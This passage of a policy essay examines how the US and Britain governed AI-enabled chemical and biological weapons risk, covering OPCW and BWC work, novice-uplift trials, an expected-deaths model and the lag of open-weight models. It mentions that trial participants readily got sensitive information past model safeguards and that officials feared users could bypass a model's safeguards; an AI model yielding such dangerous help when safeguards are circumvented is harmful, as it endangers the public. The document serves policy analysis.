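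The experiment did establish that a search through possible poisons no longer takes long. This matters because the treaty's inspectors work from lists. The general purpose criterion would outlaw any of the new molecules once someone made it to use as a weapon, but a plant would not have to declare by name a molecule that was not on a schedule.

The experiment is as much a problem for the policy that the United States and Britain chose, because the program was not a chatbot, and a company's refusal training or classifiers could not have stopped someone from running a copy at home. The 2023 American executive order came nineteen months after the paper, yet it set a lower reporting threshold for biological models but not for chemical ones.

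### What the OPCW has done about AI

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the CWC has a standing scientific board, which discussed AI at a workshop in 2017 and in part of a 2018 report. In June 2022, three months after the Urbina paper, the board held two days of talks on AI in chemistry, including its use in drug discovery and in planning chemical synthesis. In February 2023 the board recommended that the OPCW watch the field closely.

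The organisation had been monitoring AI, and it then began holding meetings about it. In April 2024 the Director-General brought in ten outside experts. AiXist (2025), a civil-society consortium on AI and existential risks, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants. A conference in Morocco that October drew 190 people from 46 member states. A research competition led to four projects on identifying chemicals and tracing their origins. In June 2025 the OPCW and China ran a four-day workshop in Shanghai for 28 member states, which the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) describes as its first training programme on AI for members. Participants discussed misuse by non-state actors, but much of the programme concerned safer factories and help for developing countries.

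The most substantial product was the advisers' report of March 2026. The Director-General had given a working group of 15 experts one year to study what AI meant for the treaty, and they made 16 recommendations. Eight concern the OPCW's use of AI, for example to process declarations, train inspectors or identify unknown chemicals. The group also suggested using the method of the 2022 experiment defensively, to map the molecules that resemble known weapons so that the OPCW could prepare to detect them.

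Three recommendations address misuse more directly. The OPCW would keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and warn them about the risks. It would partner with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals. It would also identify signs of misuse that national authorities could look for, such as unusual patterns of requests to a chemistry platform.

OPCW's scientific advisers wrote that the organisation had no authority to govern how people misuse AI, though they thought it could contribute to certification standards. They listed safeguards for the companies that supply chemistry tools: checks on users' identity and purpose, filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous abilities before release. After a year to consider the matter, the advisers had arrived at much the same measures that the US and British governments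 had been asking companies for since 2023.

That is fairly strong evidence that the measures suit the problem, but not that they should be voluntary or that companies should assess their own work. The group's interest in certification suggests otherwise.

### What Washington and London asked for

Both governments paid for some of this activity. The working group thanked the United States and the European Union for funding it. Britain and the EU funded the research competition, according to *What are the initiatives of OPCW*, a guide on thehague.com.

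The under secretary of state for arms control gave the American position in a November 2024 speech, *U.S. National Statement* (Jenkins, 2024). Jenkins announced $2 million in voluntary funding for the advisers' working groups, missions in Syria, help for Ukraine and junior staff. She acknowledged concerns about AI but was intrigued by its promise as "a tool to help us strengthen our efforts to implement the Convention".

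The Trump administration was less enthusiastic. In *Emerging Technology* in October 2025, Shampaine praised the working group's speakers and hoped that AI could "remain an apolitical, technical topic at the OPCW". She cautioned governments against using technical forums to promote political initiatives. At the same session, the United States' *Statement at the One Hundred and Tenth Session of the Executive Council* backed an OPCW budget with no cash increase, which would be a cut after inflation.

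Britain commended the Director-General's leadership on emerging technologies in November 2025, and in March 2026 Rampling welcomed the scientific board's recommendations. On resources, he specifically asked only for more industry inspections and more money for the Syria missions. Neither country asked the OPCW in these speeches to set standards for AI developers, test models or seek authority over them. They may have raised such ideas in private, but an administration that wanted AI kept "technical" probably did not press for new powers.

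Other members were not noticeably more demanding. *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026) and the Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) also welcomed the OPCW's work on AI. In *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, Ghionis (2025) spoke for the Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group on chemical and biological weapons. He told members that AI could affect far more than laboratory work, including attackers' planning and the disinformation that hides who was responsible, but he asked for voluntary funds for workshops and research. Chaudhry and Klein wanted compulsory testing of models for chemical weapons risks and limits on releasing dangerous ones, but they put those proposals to Washington.

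### What inspectors would have changed

The chemical case rules out the simplest version of the weak-treaty explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention had inspectors, laboratories and a scientific board, and both governments spoke well of it, but they did not use it to address the AI problem.

The OPCW was also harder to block than the BWC. Its members try to agree by consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide a matter of substance. In June 2018, less than four months after the Salisbury attack, Britain called a special conference at which members voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. In late 2023, within weeks of the Bletchley summit, the members adopted a decision on future chemical threats. Jenkins later said it concerned the diversion of chemicals and equipment by states and non-state actors. The two governments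 therefore knew how to widen the organisation's work.

The weak biological treaty might still explain the reliance on companies for chemical weapons, if officials turned to companies because of that treaty and let the same arrangement cover chemistry without a separate decision. The 2023 executive order and the Seoul ministerial statement both dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, and OpenAI regards the worst biological threats as more severe than the worst chemical ones. If so, the two cases would not be fully independent. This explanation is less convincing for 2025 and 2026, when the OPCW had its own experts working on AI and governments could easily have asked more of it.

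A better explanation for both cases is that neither treaty was designed to control the information that software gives a private customer. Inspectors do not solve this problem, because the customer gets the help before there is a chemical to find. This explanation is an inference, since officials did not give it as their reason either. It explains why nobody sent inspectors to OpenAI, but not why neither government publicly sought an international standard for testing what chemistry information AI models can provide. The OPCW could have helped write such a standard without inspecting anyone.

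The weakness of the biological weapons treaty is therefore at most one of the reasons the two governments relied on developers' safeguards against biological weapons. It explains why they did the same for chemical weapons only if officials never considered chemical weapons separately.

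## A threat model centred on terrorists and lone attackers

Officials in Washington and London worried that a terrorist or an angry individual, without a laboratory or a team of scientists, might use a chatbot to make a biological or chemical weapon. They seem to have reasoned roughly as follows. Treaties restrain governments, and a government that wants such a weapon can already hire experts, so a chatbot adds little to what it can do. A small group or a lone attacker has no such experts, and a chatbot could provide some of the missing expertise. The company that runs the chatbot receives the attacker's questions before anyone else could notice a plot, so it is best placed to stop him.

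Biden's 2023 executive order, Sunak's speech that October and the 2024 Seoul statement all named non-experts, terrorists or other non-state actors as the people a model might help.

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted the same threat model, writing their lower thresholds around novices and people with basic technical training. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise for senior leaders in which an extremist group used AI to engineer a virus and 60 million people died (O'Prey and Teran, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*).

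The first and last steps of the argument are harder to find in official papers. Officials named terrorists as the danger, but they did not say in any of these documents that this was why they had gone to companies instead of treaty bodies, so that link is an inference. The first step is also too simple, because both weapons conventions require governments to obey the bans themselves and to stop private people on their territory from breaking them.

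### Aum Shinrikyo and the problem of skill

The standard case in this debate is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. The cult was far richer than most terrorist groups. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction.

The cult tried biological weapons before it turned to sarin. It had money and published science to draw on, but these did not make up for its lack of practical skill, and it failed repeatedly. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought its attempt to produce botulinum toxin had probably gone wrong because its members could not keep their equipment sterile. Its attempts to spread the toxin also failed.

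Biologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. People pick it up by doing laboratory work, often beside someone who already does it well, and written instructions leave it out. Aum's failure is only partly reassuring. A chatbot just supplies more written instructions, but one that can work out why an experiment failed might have helped the cult's members, who had nobody outside the group they could safely ask what had gone wrong. This is why companies test their models on troubleshooting as well as on facts.

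Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that governments should not count on attackers' inexperience to protect them. They and their colleagues at SecureBio have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, and they say the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Aum's experience can't settle whether they are right, because it is a single case from the early 1990s, before much of today's equipment and online teaching existed.

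Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism worldwide between 1970 and 2019. Aum killed more people than that in one morning after it switched to sarin. On that record, chemical weapons have been the easier route for terrorists. Yet most experiments on whether AI helps novices have concerned biology, because the worst imaginable outcome, an epidemic, would be far larger than a chemical attack.

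### The first trials

In the earliest attempt to test the concern, in 2023, researchers asked three small groups of students without scientific training to plan a biological attack with chatbots. They concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. The exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the students would have done as well with a search engine.

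*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) summarises two studies from early 2024 that tested whether language models help people prepare biological attacks. RAND put 45 people with varying experience of biology and AI into teams and randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Judges scored the teams' attack plans, and the teams with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates. It also found no statistically significant uplift, and it noted that "information access alone is insufficient to create a biological threat".

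Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They wanted researchers to study the whole sequence from intention to attack and thought policymakers should pay more attention to specialised biological models.

Both studies came out after the Biden order and the Bletchley summit. The two governments had therefore adopted the threat model of a novice helped by AI before any published trial supported it, and they kept it when the first results were negative. That was defensible as a bet on how the technology would develop. By May 2025 Anthropic was reporting a different result. According to the online essay *How to solve AI biosecurity*, participants in the company's own trial did 2.53 times as well at planning how to acquire a biological weapon when they used Claude Opus 4. But the company's trials were small and measured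 only planning on paper.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Until 2026, few studies had tested whether chatbots help people do laboratory work, and those had ten participants or fewer. For the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not a sample of the general public.

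Between June and August 2025 the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

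The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI models did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), though chance could plausibly explain the gap. They also got further on average, and their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

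The results surprised people who study the subject. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) to predict them. Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 27 percent of participants with a model would succeed, compared with 12 percent of those without one.

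With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if access to a model had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from about 7 percent to about 12, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36 percent of the time. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both the possibility that models reduced the chance of success and an increase large enough that it would worry most governments.

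AI models clearly helped novices with computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better on their own than when novices used them, so the novices were sometimes making good answers worse.

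Nearly 90 percent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The comparison is less well controlled than Hong and colleagues', because the ten participants without a scientific background switched between the two conditions, while the other 47 each worked in only one.

### What the null result says about later models

The laboratory trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 AI models with high scores on biology tests did not give beginners a large advantage in laboratory work, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

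One reason is that the older models were often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including the wrong materials and the wrong method for a task. They report that the accuracy of such advice rose between the mid-2025 models and those of 2026. Their reanalysis suggests that novices failed both because the advice was bad and because they lacked manual skill. A newer model should help with the first problem but cannot directly fix the second. The study measured only the advice, so it does not show how many novices would succeed if they followed it.

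The trial also differed from a real plot in some ways that helped participants and others that hindered them. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed. But participants could not study at home, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks, and few of them can have been as determined as a terrorist. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on work on this trial, says nobody yet knows whether such randomised trials (RCTs) overstate or understate the effect in the real world, and recommends running one every six months.

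Evidence currently arrives too slowly for a government to wait for a positive trial before asking for safeguards. By then, people would already have stopped using the models tested. At a Washington meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models created in 2022. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last session.

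### From uplift to expected deaths

Righetti, who later helped run the laboratory trial, tried to convert uplift into expected deaths in his report for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. He considered only attacks in which one to five people, not directed by a state or a terrorist organisation, make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

His model multiplies six quantities:

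$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

*A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. *L* is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and *O* is the share of those who could also manage it in the real world without being caught. *R* is the share of capable people who would seriously try in a given year. *E* is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

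Righetti then imagines an AI system that could enable an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and help them plan an attack. The table gives his central values without and with that system. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
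| Could make a known virus (*L*) | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Could also do it in the real world (*O*) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million capable people (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack each year | 0.60%, rising to 1.21% | 0.16%, rising to 3.43% | 0.05%, rising to 1.04% |

Without the AI system, the three groups together have about a 0.81 percent chance of producing an attack in a given year. Righetti gives each attack a 20 percent chance of becoming an epidemic, so

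$$0.81\% \times 0.2 \approx 0.16\%.$$

With the AI system, the chance of an attack rises to about 5.7 percent and the chance of an epidemic to about 1.1 percent. Righetti's published figures for an epidemic are 0.15 percent without the system and 1.0 percent with it. They differ slightly from the figures calculated here because he ran 100,000 simulations with a range of values for each quantity and reported the middle result. For the same reason, he estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without the system, not the 3,750 obtained by multiplying 0.15 percent by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. With the system, he estimates 14,000.

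The table shows that, without AI, about three quarters of the danger comes from people with biology PhDs, who are less than a tenth of one percent of the total. With the AI system, most of it comes from ordinary graduates. The calculation therefore supports the officials' focus on novices only as a view of the risk that AI adds, and does not suggest that novices are the main danger today.

It also roughly estimates how much developers' safeguards could reduce the risk. If the safeguards removed nine tenths of the risk added by AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic would fall from about 1.1 percent to about 0.26 percent. They could not lower it below 0.16 percent, because that much of the risk comes from people who do not need the AI.

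All of this depends on very uncertain inputs, and the most uncertain is the number of people who would try. Righetti estimated it partly from past plots and partly from other rare crimes, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim saying that the first question about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". Making attacks easier will not add many attackers if hardly anyone wants to kill strangers indiscriminately, but it could add a lot if difficulty has deterred most of those who do. Righetti leans slightly towards the view that difficulty has deterred them, and assumes that, among people able to carry out an attack, those without biology PhDs would be twice as likely to try as those with them.

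His 90 percent ranges reflect these doubts. They overlap, running from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI system and from 0.15 to about 13 percent with it. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar middle values, 0.1 percent without the system and 0.6 percent with it. They had read his draft first, which probably pulled their answers towards his.

The 1 percent figure also assumes a model that passes Righetti's threshold and has no safeguards. Nothing in Hong and colleagues' results suggests that the models of mid-2025 passed that threshold. It is not yet known whether the models of late 2026 do, and a new laboratory trial is the obvious way to find out.

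### The objection that states are more dangerous

Many specialists think this focus leaves out the actors who could do the most harm. Governments ran the largest biological weapons programmes in history, and Righetti cites an estimate that the Soviet one cost $35 billion. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* says that Russia, North Korea and China are widely suspected of having programmes now, although all three belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. Specialised design tools could give a state's scientists ideas that no textbook contains. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, some participants wanted more attention to how AI could increase what sophisticated users can do, as well as to how it could lower barriers for everyone else.

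The usual reply is that different attackers need different defences. A policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) holds that denying information and materials may stop a lone attacker, while a state programme mostly has to be deterred. A government has territory, leaders and an economy that others can threaten. It can also train its own model or run one that anyone can download, so a refusal from an American chatbot would hardly slow it. Righetti's narrower reason for studying lone attackers is that they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to change their chances.

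This argument is a good defence of developers' safeguards as a tool against amateurs, but it is less reassuring about states. Deterrence may keep a government from using a biological weapon, but it did not keep the Soviet Union from secretly building an arsenal after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. Deterrence also requires victims to work out who attacked them, which could be hard with an engineered disease. If AI does make state programmes more capable, the task of restraining them falls to the convention, which has no means of verifying that states comply.

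The argument also leaves out skilled people who do not work for a state programme. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US government biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they ask better questions and can spot a bad answer. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the users in the five worrying cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 were also scientists. Threatening a country with retaliation does not deter such people, and a chatbot that accepts their credentials may not refuse to help them.

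The novice was a reasonable place to start in 2023, but by late 2026 companies and testers had begun to plan for other users too. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns well-funded teams, and GovAI wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* described a test of whether general-purpose models can recreate specialised biological tools that their makers have kept private. If the models can, restricting access to those tools will give less protection than their makers hope.

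### Resolution 1540, the route nobody took

If fear of terrorists led the two governments away from treaties about states, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 should still have appealed to them, because it was written for non-state actors. The national laws it requires must also cover anyone who helps or finances those actors. In 2016 the Security Council called on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when carrying out the resolution.

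At Seoul, the United States and Britain had cited the resolution. They could have asked the Council to say that a country's duties under it extend to AI developers on its territory, or asked the resolution's committee to collect reports on how governments were dealing with the problem. The public record of their AI policies in these years shows neither request, and officials do not appear to have explained why.

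Several practical reasons may explain this. Russia or China could have vetoed a new binding resolution, and Russia was already obstructing work on the biological convention. The committee reads reports from governments and has no laboratory or staff for testing an AI model. The resolution also lets each country decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective", so Washington and London did not need the Council's permission to regulate companies at home.

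Even with a veto, the committee could have gathered information, and the two governments could have described their own AI rules as a way of meeting the resolution and urged others to copy them. The threat gave them a reason to try, because a terrorist can use a model from any country, and safeguards in California and London protect people less if developers elsewhere have none. The focus on non-state attackers explains why officials wanted safeguards on chatbots, but not why those safeguards were mostly voluntary at home or why officials made no visible use of the one UN instrument written for such attackers.

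## Fast model releases and a small number of developers

Even officials who thought the UN was the right place to deal with AI and weapons had two practical reasons to go to the companies first. A company can add a filter to a model or withdraw it within days, while arms control treaties usually take years. And in 2023 so few companies were building frontier models that a government could approach each one individually. Quick action by each company would have counted for much less if a government had needed to persuade hundreds of them.

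### Treaty talks and model releases since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, the members of the BWC created their working group, whose mandate ends in December 2026.

AI models became much better at biology over those four years. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight sets of biology questions, running each set ten times, and found that they had improved dramatically. A year later, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which beat every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. They also did well on tasks they had to carry out themselves, though those results were less conclusive.

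| Date | Model released | Evidence about biology | BWC working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | ChatGPT | No controlled trial yet | Members create the group |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | No significant uplift in OpenAI's trial with 100 people | First meeting, on administrative matters |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Above the human average on OpenAI's virology questions | Talks continue |
| April 2025 | o3 | About twice the virologists' average on the Virology Capabilities Test | Russia has blocked a special conference planned for 2025 |
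| May to July 2025 | Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent | Developers cannot rule out significant help to novices | In August, delegates discuss how to choose a scientific panel |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Above all expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests | About three quarters of the report accepted, some of it provisionally |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic treats it as having reached the lower threshold | 93.5 percent accepted, some of it provisionally |
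| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic judges that it has not crossed the higher threshold | Last session about to open |

The entries in the third column are not on one scale, because testers replaced tests that had become too easy for newer models. SecureBio has tried to make models comparable with an index that combines several tests into one score. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that the index rises clearly from one generation of models to the next, although some newer models score below older ones because they refuse risky questions. These scores do not show what a novice could do in a laboratory.

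The comparison is also a little unfair to the diplomats. Nobody had asked them to write rules for AI, and new science was only one of their seven topics. But the comparison gives some idea of how long the BWC's members take to agree. According to CBW Events, the conference that created the group had encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

A completed report might not have taken effect quickly either. The group's chairman, Frederico Meyer, told delegates in August 2026 that they might have to find a way for the 2027 review conference to carry out parts of it at once. Otherwise they could start a process that would have to wait for the next one in 2032, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He also mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned that such abilities might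 outpace governments' capacity to prevent misuse.

Officials in 2023 could not have known what the table would show, but they knew how long earlier negotiations had taken. Negotiators in Geneva worked on the CWC from 1980 to 1992, and it came into force in 1997. Talks on a BWC protocol ran from 1995 to 2001 and ended without an agreement. An AI treaty begun in December 2022 would come into force in 2039 if it took as long as the CWC.

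Some agreements were reached much faster. Britain proposed a draft of the BWC in July 1969, and the finished treaty opened for signature in April 1972. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after President George W. Bush called for such a measure at the UN. Neither the treaty nor the resolution provides for inspectors, and verification is a large part of why arms control is slow. The speed of AI development is therefore a good reason to keep technical details, such as which questions a model should refuse, out of a treaty, but a weaker reason not to seek a short statement of governments' general duties.

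The one fairly clear official statement of the speed argument comes from NIST's announcement of CAISI's May 2026 agreements, which described them as "drafted with the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". This explains why CAISI liked that form of agreement in 2026, but it is only indirect evidence of what officials were thinking three years earlier.

### Testing takes time too

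Fast releases also cause problems for the two governments' arrangement. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 in between. On average, a new main model came out every seven weeks. The laboratory trial with 153 novices gave them eight weeks to do the work, and the results came out six months later.

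Outside testers have to work within the company's timetable. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model two weeks later. In a week, testers can run sets of questions and have specialists try some difficult tasks, but they can't find out whether a beginner using the model can grow a virus.

A company's speed helps most after someone has found a fault. It does little to show whether a new model is dangerous, and faster releases leave less time to find out. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 meeting on AI and biology wanted tests that kept pace with new models, and the federation suggested that the government develop a way to measure uplift quickly. That would help with tests done on a computer, but laboratory tests would still have to wait for cells and viruses to grow.

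Companies can also loosen their rules quickly. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to rewrite its policy in February 2026. Treaties are hard to abandon for many of the same reasons that they are slow to agree. A state leaving the BWC must give three months' notice and explain to the other members and the Security Council the extraordinary events that led to its decision.

### Domestic law as a third option

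Besides negotiating a treaty or accepting developers' promises, governments could pass domestic laws or use existing ones. Biden's executive order, signed eleven months after ChatGPT's release, required developers to report their test results. In the European Union, duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's governor signed a law on frontier developers the following month. All three measures came before the BWC working group had agreed on more than about half of its report.

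A law can allow for fast technical change by stating a general duty and letting an agency update the details, so the legislature does not have to vote each time a company changes a classifier. Biden's order took this approach by requiring the Commerce Department to update the definition of a reportable model as needed.

Domestic law can also be slow. Britain's promised bill did not appear in these years. In the US Senate, Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a biosecurity bill in February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) called this the most significant policy development in the field. But these delays came from politics and governments' priorities, and no consensus rule let Russia or Iran block legislation in either country. The speed of AI therefore explains why the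 two governments relied on companies rather than a treaty much better than it explains why they chose voluntary measures over binding ones.

### The chokepoint

The argument that frontier AI has a chokepoint, a narrow place that all traffic must pass through, starts with the cost of training a leading model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Few companies can afford to build such models, and most of those companies are American, which puts them within reach of a single government. Customers use the models over the internet without holding a copy, so every request reaches computers that the company controls, where a classifier can check it. If all of this is true, safeguards at a handful of companies can cover nearly everyone who uses a leading model, wherever they live.

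Epoch AI's figures from May 2026 give this picture some support. Its index combines many tests of general ability into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. All four came from American companies that did not release the models' trained parameters. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order means little, and the index does not specifically measure biology.

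The five companies with CAISI agreements in mid-2026 fit the argument fairly well. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, names them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All are American or have an American parent, and they sell access to their leading models through servers that they or their business partners run. Microsoft matters partly because it has long been such a partner, offering OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing, so the companies and the government know whom to contact.

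With so few companies involved, officials could easily see which one was missing and press it by name, whereas a treaty conference has to bring together delegates from 189 states. Meta had not signed the agreement by 24 June 2026, and the White House was publicly pressing it to submit its models, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. By September, Meta was among the six companies at the White House for the signing of a voluntary accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The six later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

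With so few developers, the US government has also been able to restrict access to a model by ordering a single company to act. When Anthropic released its Fable model to the public in 2026, officials feared that users could bypass its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, according to SecureBio. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, presumably because it could not sort its users by nationality in that time. Commerce later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

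No treaty body could have acted that fast. But SecureBio criticises the episode as improvised, with officials raising their concerns in informal conversations. It expects such improvisation to be more dangerous in biology, where it is harder to tell what a model can do. The episode also weakens the argument that the small number of companies explains the voluntary approach. If Commerce could order one company to restrict a model in an hour and a half, it could presumably have enforced a standing rule on five or six.

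Having only a few leading developers makes voluntary agreements easier to negotiate, but also makes a law easier to write and enforce. Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bind these developers by law.

### Britain's leverage

Britain has much less power over the leading AI developers than the United States does. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American group, and the other leading developers are based in the United States. A British law could still bind any company that sells to British customers, but a company that disliked the terms could release its models later in Britain than elsewhere, which would probably hurt British users more than the company.

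Britain relied mostly on offering companies useful help to get their cooperation. It had a testing team earlier than other governments, and AISI could draw on officials who know about chemical and biological weapons. When AISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, it did work that the company would otherwise have had to do itself or pay for. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to work together on testing, which gave companies another reason to cooperate with both.

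The companies had promised Sunak early access in 2023, but Politico reported in April 2024 that several of them had yet to let AISI test their models before release. Washington has since made it harder for Britain to insist on such testing. By late 2026 NIST had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), whose tasks, according to NIST, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The Fable episode also showed that Washington can control British access to American models. The order applied to foreign nationals, so it would have cut off British users even if Anthropic had been able to comply with it exactly.

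Weak leverage therefore explains voluntary agreements better in Britain than in the United States. Even in Britain it is not a full explanation, because ministers in Sunak's government and its successor spoke of legislation as something they could choose to pass.

### Models outside the chokepoint

The argument fails for any model that people can download, because the requests they give it never reach a company's servers. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran considers safeguards on open models unlikely to be robust enough to prevent misuse.

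How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading models. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. That is probably too low, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), an online newsletter. Epoch AI's test was generous, because it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a longer lag on tests with private questions, which are harder to game because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an AISI estimate of the lag in hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another.

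| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

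None of these estimates is for biology, where the lag could be shorter or longer. The lag also varies widely around the average. Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under its stricter protections, came out on 22 May 2025 and scores 143 on Epoch AI's index. Nine weeks later the Chinese company Alibaba released an open-weight model, a version of Qwen3, that scores 146. Kimi K2.6, on the other hand, came out eight months after GPT-5, which it beats by less than two points.

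The lag puts a limit on what safeguards at the leading companies can achieve. Suppose those safeguards worked perfectly, and open-weight models trailed by $L$ months. An attacker willing to use any available model would still get roughly

$$U_{\text{attacker}}(t) \approx U_{\text{frontier}}(t-L),$$

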